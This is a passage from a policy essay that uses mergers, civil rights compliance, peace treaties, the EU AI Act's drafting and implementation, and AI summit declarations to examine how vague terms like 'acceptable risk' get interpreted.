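For example, if $100 million is at stake and the court is right 70% of the time, the lawsuit has to cost between $30 million and $70 million to deter only the seller with the failed business. If it costs less, both sellers will sue. If it costs more, neither will, and buyers can walk away whenever they like. If the court is right only half the time, no cost will deter one seller but not the other.

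These costs sound high because Choi and Triantis include distraction for managers and damage to reputations as well as legal fees. The parties can also reduce the amount at stake by agreeing on a termination fee in advance. A buyer who understands the seller's position will try to leave the deal only when the business has really declined, so few of these lawsuits need to happen.

Choi and Triantis illustrate their theory with numerical examples but do not test it on data or compare vague clauses with other solutions to the same problem. They also discuss less flattering explanations for vagueness. Some advisers get paid only if the deal goes ahead, and anyone who proposes a precise exit clause may look as if they expect trouble.

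A vague contract clause can matter even if nobody wins in court with it. No Delaware court accepted a buyer's claim of a "material adverse change" until 2018. In 2001, for example, a Delaware court ordered Tyson Foods to complete its purchase of the meat company IBP, although IBP's quarterly earnings had fallen 64% in a year. The court wanted evidence of lasting harm rather than a "short-term hiccup". But when the investment firm Lone Star invoked a material adverse change clause in its 2007 purchase of the lender Accredited Home Lenders, the settlement cut the price from about $400 million to $295 million.

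Merger contracts therefore support the first prediction, since courts gradually give the phrase a meaning and the parties bargain with those rulings in mind. They also slightly support the third prediction, about what applies in the meantime, because precise limits on Wyeth's spending gave the buyer some protection while the meaning of the vague clause remained unsettled.

This defence of vagueness doesn't carry over well to AI companies. In a merger, the party that knows most about the business brings the lawsuit and can gain a great deal by winning. A regulator or member of the public suing an AI company over a broken safety promise would know far less than the company, and the benefits of winning would be spread across society. High litigation costs would then deter good cases along with bad ones. Anyone who defends "acceptable risk" by pointing to merger contracts needs to explain who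 would sue and how they would get the evidence.

### How employers interpreted civil rights law

Courts also have the final say on what US employment law means, but employers interpreted much of it first. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin without clearly defining "discrimination". *Organizations and Law*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on the sociologist Lauren Edelman, explains that this left organisations to work out what compliance meant.

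*Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (Edelman, 1992) used a survey of 346 organisations to study how employers responded to anti-discrimination law. Many created equal-opportunity offices and wrote anti-discrimination rules, which were visible signs that they took the law seriously. Edelman argued that laws encourage this response when they are ambiguous, focus more on procedures than results, and are weakly enforced.

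Edelman called these structures symbolic because an employer could create them without changing whom it hired or promoted. Some may still have helped workers, but data on when organisations set up an office don't show whether discrimination fell afterwards.

Her later book, *Working Law* (Edelman 2016), examines how courts treat these structures. It argues that judges defer to symbolic compliance, so that the law comes to depend on practices that the regulated organisations invented. For example, many employers had adopted complaints procedures well before 1998, when the US Supreme Court held that employers can sometimes avoid liability for a supervisor's harassment if they had a reasonable complaints procedure and the employee unreasonably failed to use it.

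This complicates the first prediction, because an outside interpreter may be less of a safeguard if it arrives late. By then, the companies' own reading can look like normal practice. It also makes the second prediction, about deadlines, more important, because the longer a term stays open, the more time companies have to establish their reading. Industry has another opportunity to do so when it helps write the standards, as it does in Europe.

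Edelman's account probably applies to AI better than the merger research does. Safety frameworks, responsible officers and risk reports are visible structures of the same kind, and their existence is much easier to check than their effect on risk. A judge deciding whether a company took "reasonable care" may well start with what other AI companies do. Workers who suffered discrimination could sue, so courts had many chances to examine what employers had done. The AI case is more worrying because a company that accepts too much catastrophic risk may give nobody grounds to sue until the catastrophe happens.

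### Two peace agreements

Diplomats often call deliberately open wording "constructive ambiguity". The standard example is UN Security Council Resolution 242, adopted unanimously after the 1967 Six-Day War. The English text calls on Israel to withdraw from "territories occupied in the recent conflict". Because it omits "the" before "territories", Israel could read it as meaning some of them, while Arab governments read it as meaning all. The resolution set no deadline and named nobody to settle the question, and the disagreement has lasted ever since.

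Northern Ireland's Good Friday Agreement of 1998 was similarly ambiguous about disarmament, but the dispute over it eventually ended. The negotiators had some reason to think precise wording would fail. In 1995 the British government had demanded that the Irish Republican Army (IRA) give up some weapons before its political ally, Sinn Féin, could join formal talks. The IRA refused, and in February 1996 it ended its ceasefire with a bomb in London. Sinn Féin joined the talks in 1997, after the IRA had declared a new ceasefire and the government had dropped that precondition.

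The Good Friday Agreement committed the parties to "use any influence they may have" to achieve the disarmament of all paramilitary groups within two years. Many unionists, who wanted Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, thought this meant that the IRA had to start disarming before Sinn Féin could enter government. The British prime minister, Tony Blair, encouraged them by writing to their leader, David Trimble, that in his view disarmament should begin straight away. Sinn Féin replied that it had promised only to use its influence, and that the agreement did not make disarmament a condition for taking office.

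The parties argued about this for a year and a half before they formed a government in December 1999. The IRA kept its weapons, and Britain suspended the new government after ten weeks. In May 2000, the month of the two-year deadline, the IRA promised to put its weapons "beyond use", and the government returned. Trimble resigned in July 2001 because the IRA had not yet disarmed, and it put its first weapons beyond use that October. In September 2005, more than five years after the deadline, an independent commission reported that the IRA had finished disarming.

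The ambiguous text succeeded overall, since the IRA disarmed and Northern Ireland did not return to war. But the dispute over disarmament repeatedly disrupted Northern Ireland's government, and Trimble's party lost its lead among unionist voters to a harder-line rival. Because this is only one case, nobody can know whether a precise text would have failed again in 1998. The collapse of the ceasefire in 1996 makes that plausible, although the demand that the IRA give up its weapons was not the only cause of the collapse.

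The deadline achieved little by itself, which fits the second prediction. The terms that applied in the meantime seem to have mattered more. The early release of prisoners required only that their group maintain its ceasefire, so it gave the IRA no reason to disarm quickly. Sinn Féin's place in government did give it a reason, because unionists could bring the government down, and the IRA made its main early concessions when the government had collapsed or was about to. The IRA also faced other pressures, especially after the attacks of September 2001 made Americans less tolerant of armed groups.

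No neutral body ruled on what the disarmament clause required. The commission could verify that weapons were gone, but it couldn't declare a party in breach. The vague text worked anyway, perhaps because each side could withhold something the other wanted. This is a partial exception to the first prediction, but few AI pledges could work this way, because the government usually gives signatories nothing it could later withhold.

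Israel had more control over what happened during its dispute with Jordan. Their 1994 peace treaty divided the water of the rivers they shared. Israel would take extra water from the Yarmouk river in winter and transfer the same amount to Jordan in summer, but the treaty did not specify what should happen in a drought. It also envisaged another 50 million cubic metres a year for Jordan. The countries promised only to "cooperate in finding sources" for this water and did not settle who would pay.

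Fischhendler's *Ambiguity in Transboundary Environmental Dispute Resolution* (2008) points out that earlier studies of water cooperation had overlooked the role of ambiguity. The Israel-Jordan peace treaty left open questions to a Joint Water Committee with three members from each government. According to Harvard's Program on Negotiation, which draws on his work, this let the negotiators postpone politically sensitive issues and avoid a backlash at home. The committee had a year to produce a plan for the extra water but did not reach a lasting solution in that time.

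A severe drought then hit the region in the winter of 1998–99. In March 1999 Israel announced it would cut its deliveries to Jordan by more than half. Israel thought the two countries should share the shortage, while Jordan insisted that the quantities in the treaty were fixed. After Jordan protested, Israel largely restored the deliveries.

*When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive* (Fischhendler, 2008) uses this agreement to study when "constructive" ambiguity turns destructive. The sequence of events suggests that drought was part of the reason it did here. Both readings of the treaty required roughly the same deliveries in a wet year, so the gap did no harm. They required very different amounts in a drought, so the two countries had to settle the question when both were short of water.

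The failure was limited, because the treaty survived and Jordan got most of its water. But the case partly supports all four predictions. The committee had equal numbers from each side and could easily deadlock, which left Israel free to act first on its own reading of the treaty. Missing the committee's deadline had no consequences. Israel also held the water while the two sides argued, and could only gain from delay while the drought lasted. It backed down anyway, probably because it valued peace with Jordan more than the water.

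An AI company is in much the same position as Israel was, because it controls the model while others argue about whether the model is safe to release. The phrase "acceptable risk" may cause little trouble while models are clearly below the danger line and the company has no urgent reason to release them. The equivalent of a drought would be a model close to the line when a competitor is about to launch its own. People outside an AI company usually have nothing like Jordan's seats on the committee or the peace treaty that Israel wanted to keep.

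## Negotiating records on the EU AI Act and summit declarations

The EU AI Act has a fairly complete drafting record, which helps show who left its terms open. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021. The Council, which represents national governments, adopted its own version in December 2022, and the European Parliament adopted another in June 2023. Negotiators from the three institutions then worked out the final text in closed meetings called trilogues and reached a deal in December 2023. The drafts therefore show what each institution wanted more clearly than why it made concessions.

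### The Act's main open terms

Companies have to decide what a few open terms mean before they can tell whether they comply with the Act. Lawyers could defend at least two readings of each.

| Provision | Wording | Reading that asks less of companies | Reading that asks more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 3(65), on the most capable models | "Systemic risk" is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" | Only dangers that weaker models could not create, such as expert help with a pandemic weapon | Also harms that spread because many products use the model, such as biased medical advice |
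| Article 6(3), on which sensitive uses escape the strict rules | The system does not pose "a significant risk of harm" | Harm has to be likely as well as serious | A small chance of grave harm, such as a wrongful deportation, is enough |
| Article 6(3) | "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making" | A tool that summarises asylum files only prepares work for the official who decides | A summary that omits a threat to the applicant's life can change the decision |
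| Article 9(5), on the risk that remains after safeguards | "judged to be acceptable" | Reducing the risk further would cost far more than it is worth | Some harms, such as unlawful discrimination, are unacceptable at any cost |
| Article 53(1)(d), on training data | "a sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used | The summary names the main datasets and describes the rest in general terms | Authors can find out from it whether the developer used their work |

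The full definition of systemic risk also requires the risk to have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. The risk must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". A January 2024 draft joined reach and harm with "and" instead of "or", so a risk needed both. The change widened the definition, though it is unclear from the drafts whether the negotiators intended this or the edit was only stylistic.

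The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, which adds a relative threshold. In principle, an unchanged model could leave the category once competitors had released better ones.

Article 6(3) has the most revealing history. An annex to the Act lists sensitive uses of AI, such as hiring, credit scoring and asylum decisions. In the Commission's proposal, every system on the list was automatically high-risk. The rule was clear, but it would have covered software that did little more than sort files. The Council wanted to exempt systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament wanted to cover only systems that posed a "significant risk", but it defined the phrase by the severity, intensity, probability and duration of the effects and the people they could reach. It also wanted companies that claimed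 an exemption to notify the authorities, who would have three months to object.

The final text keeps Parliament's phrase without the definition or the three-month review. A company now assesses its own system, documents its reasons and registers the system in an EU database. In October 2023 Parliament's legal service had warned that such exemptions would leave developers to classify their own systems and create legal uncertainty. The negotiators knew of the problem and had a more precise version. They may have dropped that version to be lenient with companies, or because they doubted that national authorities had the staff to review every notice.

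The negotiators did add some precision elsewhere, by specifying that any listed system that profiles people is high-risk and by writing four conditions for the exemption, such as performing "a narrow procedural task". These conditions are ambiguous in the narrow sense, because the exemption applies where a system meets "any" of them. That could mean that meeting one is enough, or that the system must also pose no significant risk. If one is enough, the asylum tool in the table is exempt because it performs a preparatory task. If the system must also pose no significant risk, the omitted threat to the applicant's life still matters.

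Article 9(5) does not specify who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so the company makes the first judgement. Parliament's version required the risk to be "reasonably" judged acceptable and the company to share its reasoning with the customers who deployed the system. The final text contains neither requirement. An authority can probably still reject an absurd judgement, but it has less text to cite in doing so.

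The less demanding reading of "acceptable" resembles a common test in safety engineering, under which a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". The company keeps adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than its benefit. Suppose that software for detecting welfare fraud wrongly flags 6% of claimants from one ethnic group and 4% of everyone else, and that closing the gap would double the price. An engineer could call the gap acceptable under this test. A lawyer could answer that no saving makes unlawful discrimination acceptable, and that Article 9 requires companies to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible", a phrase that does not mention cost.

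The words "sufficiently detailed" came from Parliament, which wanted a public summary of copyrighted training data. The final Act requires a summary of all training content. However, one of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the law, describes the summary as "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". Kaminski and Selbst explain in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* that recitals directly affect how EU courts interpret a law, so publishers can cite the article and developers can cite the recital. The negotiators left the AI Office, part of the Commission, to decide how detailed the summary must be by requiring it to provide a template.

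### What the fixed figure settles

By contrast, the Act's presumption for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, in Article 51, is precise. A common way to estimate the number of operations is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (fragments of words) and then by six, so a developer and its critics would get the same answer from the same figures. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 9 × 10^24 operations if it is trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is just below the threshold, and 1.2 × 10^25 if it is trained on 20 trillion, which is above it.

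The compute threshold is somewhat flexible. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. Under the recitals, computation used to generate synthetic training data also counts toward the threshold, and outsiders would find it hard to estimate.

More importantly, the figure only determines which developers have the extra duties. A developer whose model exceeds it still has to work out which systemic risks the model poses and how far to reduce them, and the Act gives no figures to guide those decisions. The dispute over foundation models helps to explain why the negotiators defined who was covered much more precisely than what those companies had to do.

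### The dispute over foundation models

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no specific rules for foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks and which the final Act calls general-purpose. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Parliament proposed requiring all their providers to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, the environment and democracy. By October 2023 the negotiators were moving towards a tiered system, with stricter duties for more powerful models.

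In November, Germany, France and Italy turned against this approach and endangered the whole Act, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). Their informal position paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), opposed "un-tested norms" and a "two-tier approach", and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead.

Under this proposal, developers would have to publish a model card for each model, describing its capabilities, limits and safety test results. The content would follow "best practices within the developers community". A governance body "could" check the cards, but nobody would face sanctions at first. Governments might add sanctions after an observation period if developers had repeatedly failed to correct breaches.

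The three governments wrote that the Act's definitions "should be clear and precise", but they asked only that model cards address "some level of transparency and security".

France, Germany and Italy justified their position by saying that the risks lay in how people used AI "rather than in the technology itself". They also wanted European companies to be able to compete. Verdict's *Germany, France and Italy agree on future AI regulation* reports another argument, that binding only the largest providers could reduce trust in smaller European ones. Taylor Wessing attributed the change to pressure from domestic AI companies. Critics at the time named the French start-up Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha. The position paper is strong evidence that the three governments wanted looser duties, but weaker evidence of their motives, because a government that wanted to protect a national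 company would be unlikely to say so in writing.

France, Germany and Italy needed only one more government to block the law in the Council. Blocking a proposal takes at least four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population, and these three represented about 47%.

Spain negotiated for the EU governments because it held the Council's rotating presidency. According to IAPP's *Countries offer conflicting resolutions on EU AI Act negotiations snag* (2023), the Spanish state secretary for AI, Carme Artigas, said that negotiators should be open to changing the rules for foundation models while preserving transparency requirements. She said this during the talks, so it was partly a bargaining position, but it suggests that the presidency was more willing to give up other duties than transparency.

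Parliament still insisted on binding rules. The Commission proposed a compromise that, in Taylor Wessing's assessment, kept the tiers but weakened the regulation overall. The institutions reached a deal on 8 December, after three days of talks.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | The Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All foundation models | All foundation models, with no stricter tier | All general-purpose models, with a stricter tier for systemic risk |
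| Main duties | Reduce foreseeable risks, test models and register them | Publish model cards | Document models; in the stricter tier, also assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| Source of the details | Mostly the law itself | Developers' best practices and a code of conduct | A code of practice, and later harmonised standards |
| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Fines, but only from a year after the duties begin |

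Parliament got binding duties, a stricter tier and fines, while the three governments got a code that would supply much of the detail and a first year without fines, similar to the observation period they had proposed. Parliament's text had also mentioned using independent experts to identify risks and evaluate models. The corresponding duties in the final Act don't mention these experts or specify how much risk a developer may leave in place.

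The computing threshold may have made the stricter tier easier to accept. The Commission expected the tier to cover OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, while the models that Mistral and Aleph Alpha had released by then were below the threshold. The public record doesn't show that anyone chose the figure for this reason.

French President Emmanuel Macron criticised the deal within days, but all 27 governments approved it in February 2024. This sequence is better evidence than the Seoul pledge that open wording makes agreement possible, because here three governments rejected a more demanding text and later accepted a looser one. It is not proof, since the three also won other concessions at the same time and may have exaggerated how close they were to blocking the law.

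### Who should fill in the gaps

Defenders of the compromise usually argue that legislators lacked the expertise to write the details and that the technology was moving too fast. The drafting history partly supports this. The Commission proposed the law 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and a list of safety tests for 2021 models would have been out of date before the Act took effect. Standards bodies and the Commission can also revise technical documents more easily than Parliament and the Council can amend a law.

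Kaminski and Selbst are more worried about this arrangement. They call the Act a "legal exoskeleton", a hard legal frame around a much softer interior. For example, the Act requires training data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". Companies can't tell from this whether a given dataset is good enough, so they will look to the harmonised standards, which Kaminski and Selbst expect to become the law in practice. Private organisations write these standards, and Kaminski and Selbst consider it "downright bizarre" to give such bodies decisions about fundamental rights. They also think the arrangement could import American and Chinese preferences, because European standards bodies have to take account of existing international standards.

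They acknowledge several safeguards. The Commission requests the standards, can reject inadequate ones, and can write its own specifications. The Act requires a balanced representation of interests when organisations draft the standards. In 2024 the EU's highest court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, so they are not purely private rules.

The courts may not become involved for a long time, however. European data protection law lets people sue companies and regulators, and national courts can refer difficult questions to the EU court. The AI Act gives people no general right to sue AI providers and relies mainly on product-safety authorities for enforcement. Some cases will still reach the courts in other ways. Kaminski and Selbst mention a Bulgarian court that has already referred questions about the Act in a dispute over automated phone bills. But if such cases are rare,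 companies and standards bodies could spend years establishing their own reading of the Act, much as American employers did with civil rights law.

The argument from expertise is strong for some of the open terms and weak for others. In the welfare-fraud example, engineers know more than legislators about how to measure the gap between the error rates, but not about how large a gap society should tolerate. Legislators may still have had political reasons not to decide, such as the risk of failing to agree or of writing a bad number into law for years. Those reasons don't explain why a technical committee should decide instead.

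When legislators amended the Act in 2026, they showed that they could write detailed provisions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of "safety component" because the old one did not provide "the necessary clarity". It also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and a recital lists the body parts that count and excludes cartoonish depictions. But the ban also introduced an open term by requiring developers whose systems could foreseeably produce such images to have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The recital explains this term partly by referring to "state-of-the-art measures".

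The same amendment loosened the duty to train staff about AI. Companies originally had to do their best to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development, but are explicitly not required to guarantee any specific level. According to the recitals, the stricter duty did not suit every company and was a burden, particularly for small ones. This official explanation may be incomplete, but it shows that the legislators weakened the duty on purpose.

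Legislators did not change the wording of Articles 3(65), 6(3), 9, 51 and 53. This weakens the claim that open terms are temporary gaps they will fill once they know more. They may have been waiting for the standards and guidance meant to explain these terms, so the unchanged wording doesn't show that they preferred vagueness.

### A vague declaration that two governments refused

Summit declarations have no standards body or court behind them, so governments risk little by signing. The statement from the Paris summit of February 2025 should have been especially easy to accept. Its signatories promised to make AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", and to "continue the work on AI transparency". The AI Action Summit (2025) lists 58 countries as signatories, including China, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. The United Kingdom and the United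 States refused to sign.

Officials had largely finished the text before the leaders arrived. The Council of the European Union recorded that all its delegations had voted by 6 February to endorse it. A draft from 7 February, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), is almost identical to the final version. The main difference is a sentence on governance. In the draft, participants had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the final text, they only "take notes of efforts and discussions" in international forums. Someone may have objected to the mapping, or the participants may not have done enough of it to mention.

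A British minister later gave the government's reasons in writing to a member of the House of Lords (Twycross, 2025). The UK agreed with much of the declaration but thought it "did not provide enough practical clarity on global governance" or sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The complaint has some basis, because the declaration doesn't assign any government a task in AI governance, and a footnote in the February draft limited it to civil uses of AI.

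Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was not convinced by this explanation. He said it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The prime minister's office gave LBC a broader explanation, saying that the text did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security" (*UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*, 2025). It denied that the decision was linked to the American refusal.

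The American government did not give its reasons. The Law Gazette concluded that the two countries had declined "apparently for contrary reasons", with the British finding the text too weak. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, reported that Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit that "excessive regulation" could stifle the industry. If that concern explains the American decision, vague wording failed in two ways in Paris. The UK found too little in the text to justify signing, while the US may have objected to the text's direction even though it required almost nothing. A phrase such as "global governance" can signal a political position while leaving every detail open.

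### Delhi's wider agreement

The declaration of the next summit, the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi, was even less demanding, and both governments signed it. It lists 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The list includes the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia, but some Paris signatories are missing, including Nigeria, South Africa and Thailand.

The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration, while "governance", "safety" and "risk" don't appear. In the section on security, the signatories recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". In most other sections, they "take note" of a voluntary platform, charter or set of principles. This wording requires so little of governments that the agreement would be very hard to breach.

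The drafting record suggests India cared a good deal about the number of signatures. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft from 10 February, matches the final text almost word for word. India nevertheless published the declaration a day late. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said there was already a "huge consensus" and that "we are just trying to maximise the number", according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026). He had more than 70 signatories then and hoped for over 80.

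Britain's signature on the Delhi text makes its official explanation for not signing in Paris harder to accept in full. The Delhi text is less clear on global governance, which it never mentions, and it doesn't discuss national security either. British priorities may have changed in the intervening year. It is also possible that the UK did not want to sign without the US in 2025, despite its denial, and no longer faced that problem in 2026, but two decisions are too few to establish either explanation.

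Washington's reasons for signing the Delhi text are easier to infer. During the summit, White House official Michael Kratsios said "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the US may support voluntary, non-binding cooperation while opposing formal global governance. The Delhi text fits that position well. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, called it "another round of generic voluntary promises" in an interview published in Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure trustworthy robust AI* (2026). She took the American signature as a sign that the industry approved of the agenda.

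The EU described the same declaration very differently. On the day Kratsios rejected global governance, the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) presented the EU's endorsement as reaffirming its commitment to "strengthening global AI governance". Both sides could sign because the declaration does not address global governance and requires nothing that would force them to settle the disagreement.

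## Implementation records on the AI Act's open terms

The AI Act became law in August 2024, but many of its open terms gave companies little guidance without further explanation. Five kinds of document or decision explain these terms, and they differ in who issues them and in their legal force.

| | Who decides | Legal force | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Independent experts chosen by the AI Office, with comments from about 1,000 participants | Voluntary, but helps signatories show that they comply | 2 May 2025 | Published on 10 July 2025 |
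| Commission guidelines | The Commission | Not binding, but show how it will read the Act | 2 February 2026 for the guidelines on high-risk systems | Missed that date and a later one |
| Harmonised standards | Experts from national standards bodies | Voluntary, but create a presumption of compliance | 30 April 2025, later 31 August 2025 | First one published in October 2026 |
| Decisions on general-purpose models | The Commission, through its AI Office | Binding, with fines | Possible since 2 August 2026 | Only requests for information so far |
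| Court rulings | Judges of the EU's courts | Final | No date | Depend on somebody bringing a case |

The dates for the standards come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. Foxxelabs' *EU Commission Delays Critical AI Act High-Risk System Guidance for Second Time* reported the missed dates for the guidelines.

Authorities and courts will presume that a company following a harmonised standard meets the requirements the standard covers. The Code gives its signatories less protection. They can cite it as evidence, but in its 2026 amendment of the Act the European Union described such codes as having "limited legal effect". The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, so the makers of the most capable models have only the Code.

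### How "systemic risk" became a company's own test

The Code's safety and security chapter takes the duty in Article 55 to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks and turns it into a procedure:

1. The company identifies the risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also has to look for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights.
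2. For each compulsory risk, it defines measurable tiers based on what the model can do. At least one tier has to be higher than the model has reached.
3. It explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, justifies the method and adds a safety margin.
4. It goes ahead with the model only if it has judged the risks acceptable, and it sends the AI Office a report with its reasoning.

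This narrows the term "systemic risk" considerably, since a company can no longer argue that cyberattacks are outside the definition. But the company still decides what is acceptable. Suppose a model raises a novice's success rate on a laboratory task from 10% to 25%. One company might set its critical tier at a doubling of the success rate, which this model has passed, while another might set it at a success rate of 50%, well above this model's result. Both tiers are measurable. The AI Office could reject the second company's justification, but the Code gives no figure to compare the tier with.

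The procedure still requires more of companies than the Seoul pledge did. They have to write down their criteria and defend them to a regulator that can fine them for misleading answers. They also need independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The last exception could become important because few organisations can test for these risks.

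The Code is much more precise on other questions. Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code sets a limit of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

The Commission also settled much of the argument over the "sufficiently detailed" summary of training data, with a compromise between publishers and developers. Its template, published in July 2025, requires developers to list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, by amount of content (smaller companies can list fewer). A newspaper can probably tell from the list whether a developer used its website, but a novelist can't tell whether a particular book was in the data.

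A reporting deadline and a list of domains were probably easier to settle than a common limit on acceptable risk, because only the limit might stop someone from selling a model.

### What changed between the drafts

The experts published three drafts before the final Code, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. None of the drafts set a common limit on acceptable risk, so the experts didn't remove one when they wrote the final Code.

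The list of risks changed between drafts. The first draft included large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research alongside the risks that later became compulsory. By the third draft, discrimination had moved to an optional list, and civil society groups objected. The final text partly reversed this. It still doesn't include discrimination among the four compulsory risks, but it requires companies to examine possible risks to fundamental rights and decide whether any are systemic.

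This was part of the disagreement the negotiators had left open in Article 3(65). The Code favours the narrower reading, which covers only dangers specific to advanced models, but lets a company adopt the broader one. The drafts don't show who asked for each change, and the drafters may simply have thought discrimination was easier to regulate in particular uses, such as hiring.

### Who signed

The Commission listed more than 20 signatories on 1 August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. No Chinese developer was on the list. As an incentive to sign, the Commission had said that in the first year the AI Office would treat signatories that hadn't yet implemented everything as acting in good faith.

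Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the Code introduced "legal uncertainties" for developers and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The first complaint is a little odd, because the Code is more specific than the law it explains. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with Article 55 and convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate, which seems even less certain. The second complaint is stronger, because if the Code requires things that the Act doesn't, a signatory has given up arguments it might have won in court.

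xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called other parts of the rules "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and described the copyright chapter as overreach. xAI therefore accepted the chapter that lets a company write its own risk criteria and rejected the two on transparency and copyright, which contain more fixed requirements. This fits the theory that a bound party prefers terms it can interpret itself, although xAI was also facing expensive copyright disputes, and one company's choice is weak evidence either way.

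Google signed but complained that the Act and the Code could slow AI in Europe. Signing doesn't show that Google or other companies agreed with the Commission about what the Code requires.

### What happens when people apply the text

The Code concerns a small number of developers. Far more companies need to know whether they are selling a high-risk system, and researchers tried to answer that question before the Act was finished.

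In *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, the German institute appliedAI (2023) applied the draft Act's risk classes to 106 AI systems that businesses use. It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not clearly classify the other 40%. The high-risk share could therefore have been from 18% to 58%, while the Commission had expected 5% to 15%. The unclear cases were mostly in critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety.

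The sample wasn't representative, and the institute's experts may have found some cases harder than a regulator would. The draft also lacked the exemption in Article 6(3) of the final Act for systems without "a significant risk of harm". The exemption may have made some cases clearer, such as software that only converts files, but it requires a new judgement about every system that might qualify.

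Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Study about the Estimated Impact of the AI Act*, classified projects from a German database with the help of computer scientists and lawyers. They estimated that the Act would regulate only about 30% of the projects, so the two studies give different impressions of how much it covers. Both studies often found it unclear whether a provision applied.

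Companies' own guesses are less reliable. In an earlier appliedAI survey of 113 European AI start-ups, 33% thought their systems would be high-risk. Some had probably not studied the draft closely, and companies that oppose a law have a reason to exaggerate its reach.

*“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) reports what people said about the adopted AI Act in 15 interviews and a workshop with 15 participants from companies, associations and civil society groups. Companies generally supported the Act's risk-based approach but struggled to classify their systems. The researchers identified reactions including "vague compliance", "calculated non-compliance", avoiding high-risk products, and positioning products to minimise regulatory exposure.

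The study includes too few interviews to show how common these reactions are, and an industry body, the German AI Association, supported it and helped to find participants. But civil society groups, which opposed weakening the law, also wanted more guidance. The reactions complicate Feldman and Lifshitz's finding that vague limits are harder to game. A company that does not know exactly where the limit is may redesign its product to stay well away from it, or decide that it is unlikely to get caught.

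This evidence suggests that uncertainty caused problems before anyone enforced the law, and that some companies responded by dropping useful products while others went ahead despite the risk. It does not show how well the Act protected people, because the high-risk duties did not yet apply.

### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus

The harmonised standards were supposed to remove much of this uncertainty. A joint committee of two private European organisations, CEN and CENELEC, writes them. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022) reports that the experts on its working groups are volunteers, unpaid by these organisations, and that confidentiality rules prevent them from revealing their discussions. National bodies, which usually charge members a fee, comment and vote on the drafts. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory calculated in January 2025 that more than half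 of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies.

The committee has a hard job because its experts have to reach consensus. When national bodies disagree about a topic, a working group can leave it out of the standard, so a conflict that legislators passed to the committee can remain unresolved.

Even a complete standard may not define "acceptable" risk. It could specify to whom the risk has to be acceptable, which experts should judge it and when to consult the people affected. But Pouget and colleagues think numerical limits are unlikely. A food standard can limit lead to a set number of parts per million because scientists have decades of experience with lead in food. High-risk AI ranges from exam software to medical devices, and much of it is new. The standard will probably improve the procedure for judging whether a risk is acceptable but leave the judgement to the company.

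The delay soon had political effects. CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline on 30 April 2025, and by late May the Commission was considering postponing parts of the Act. Poland proposed a pause in June. In July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay, complaining that the EU's rules were unclear and overlapping.

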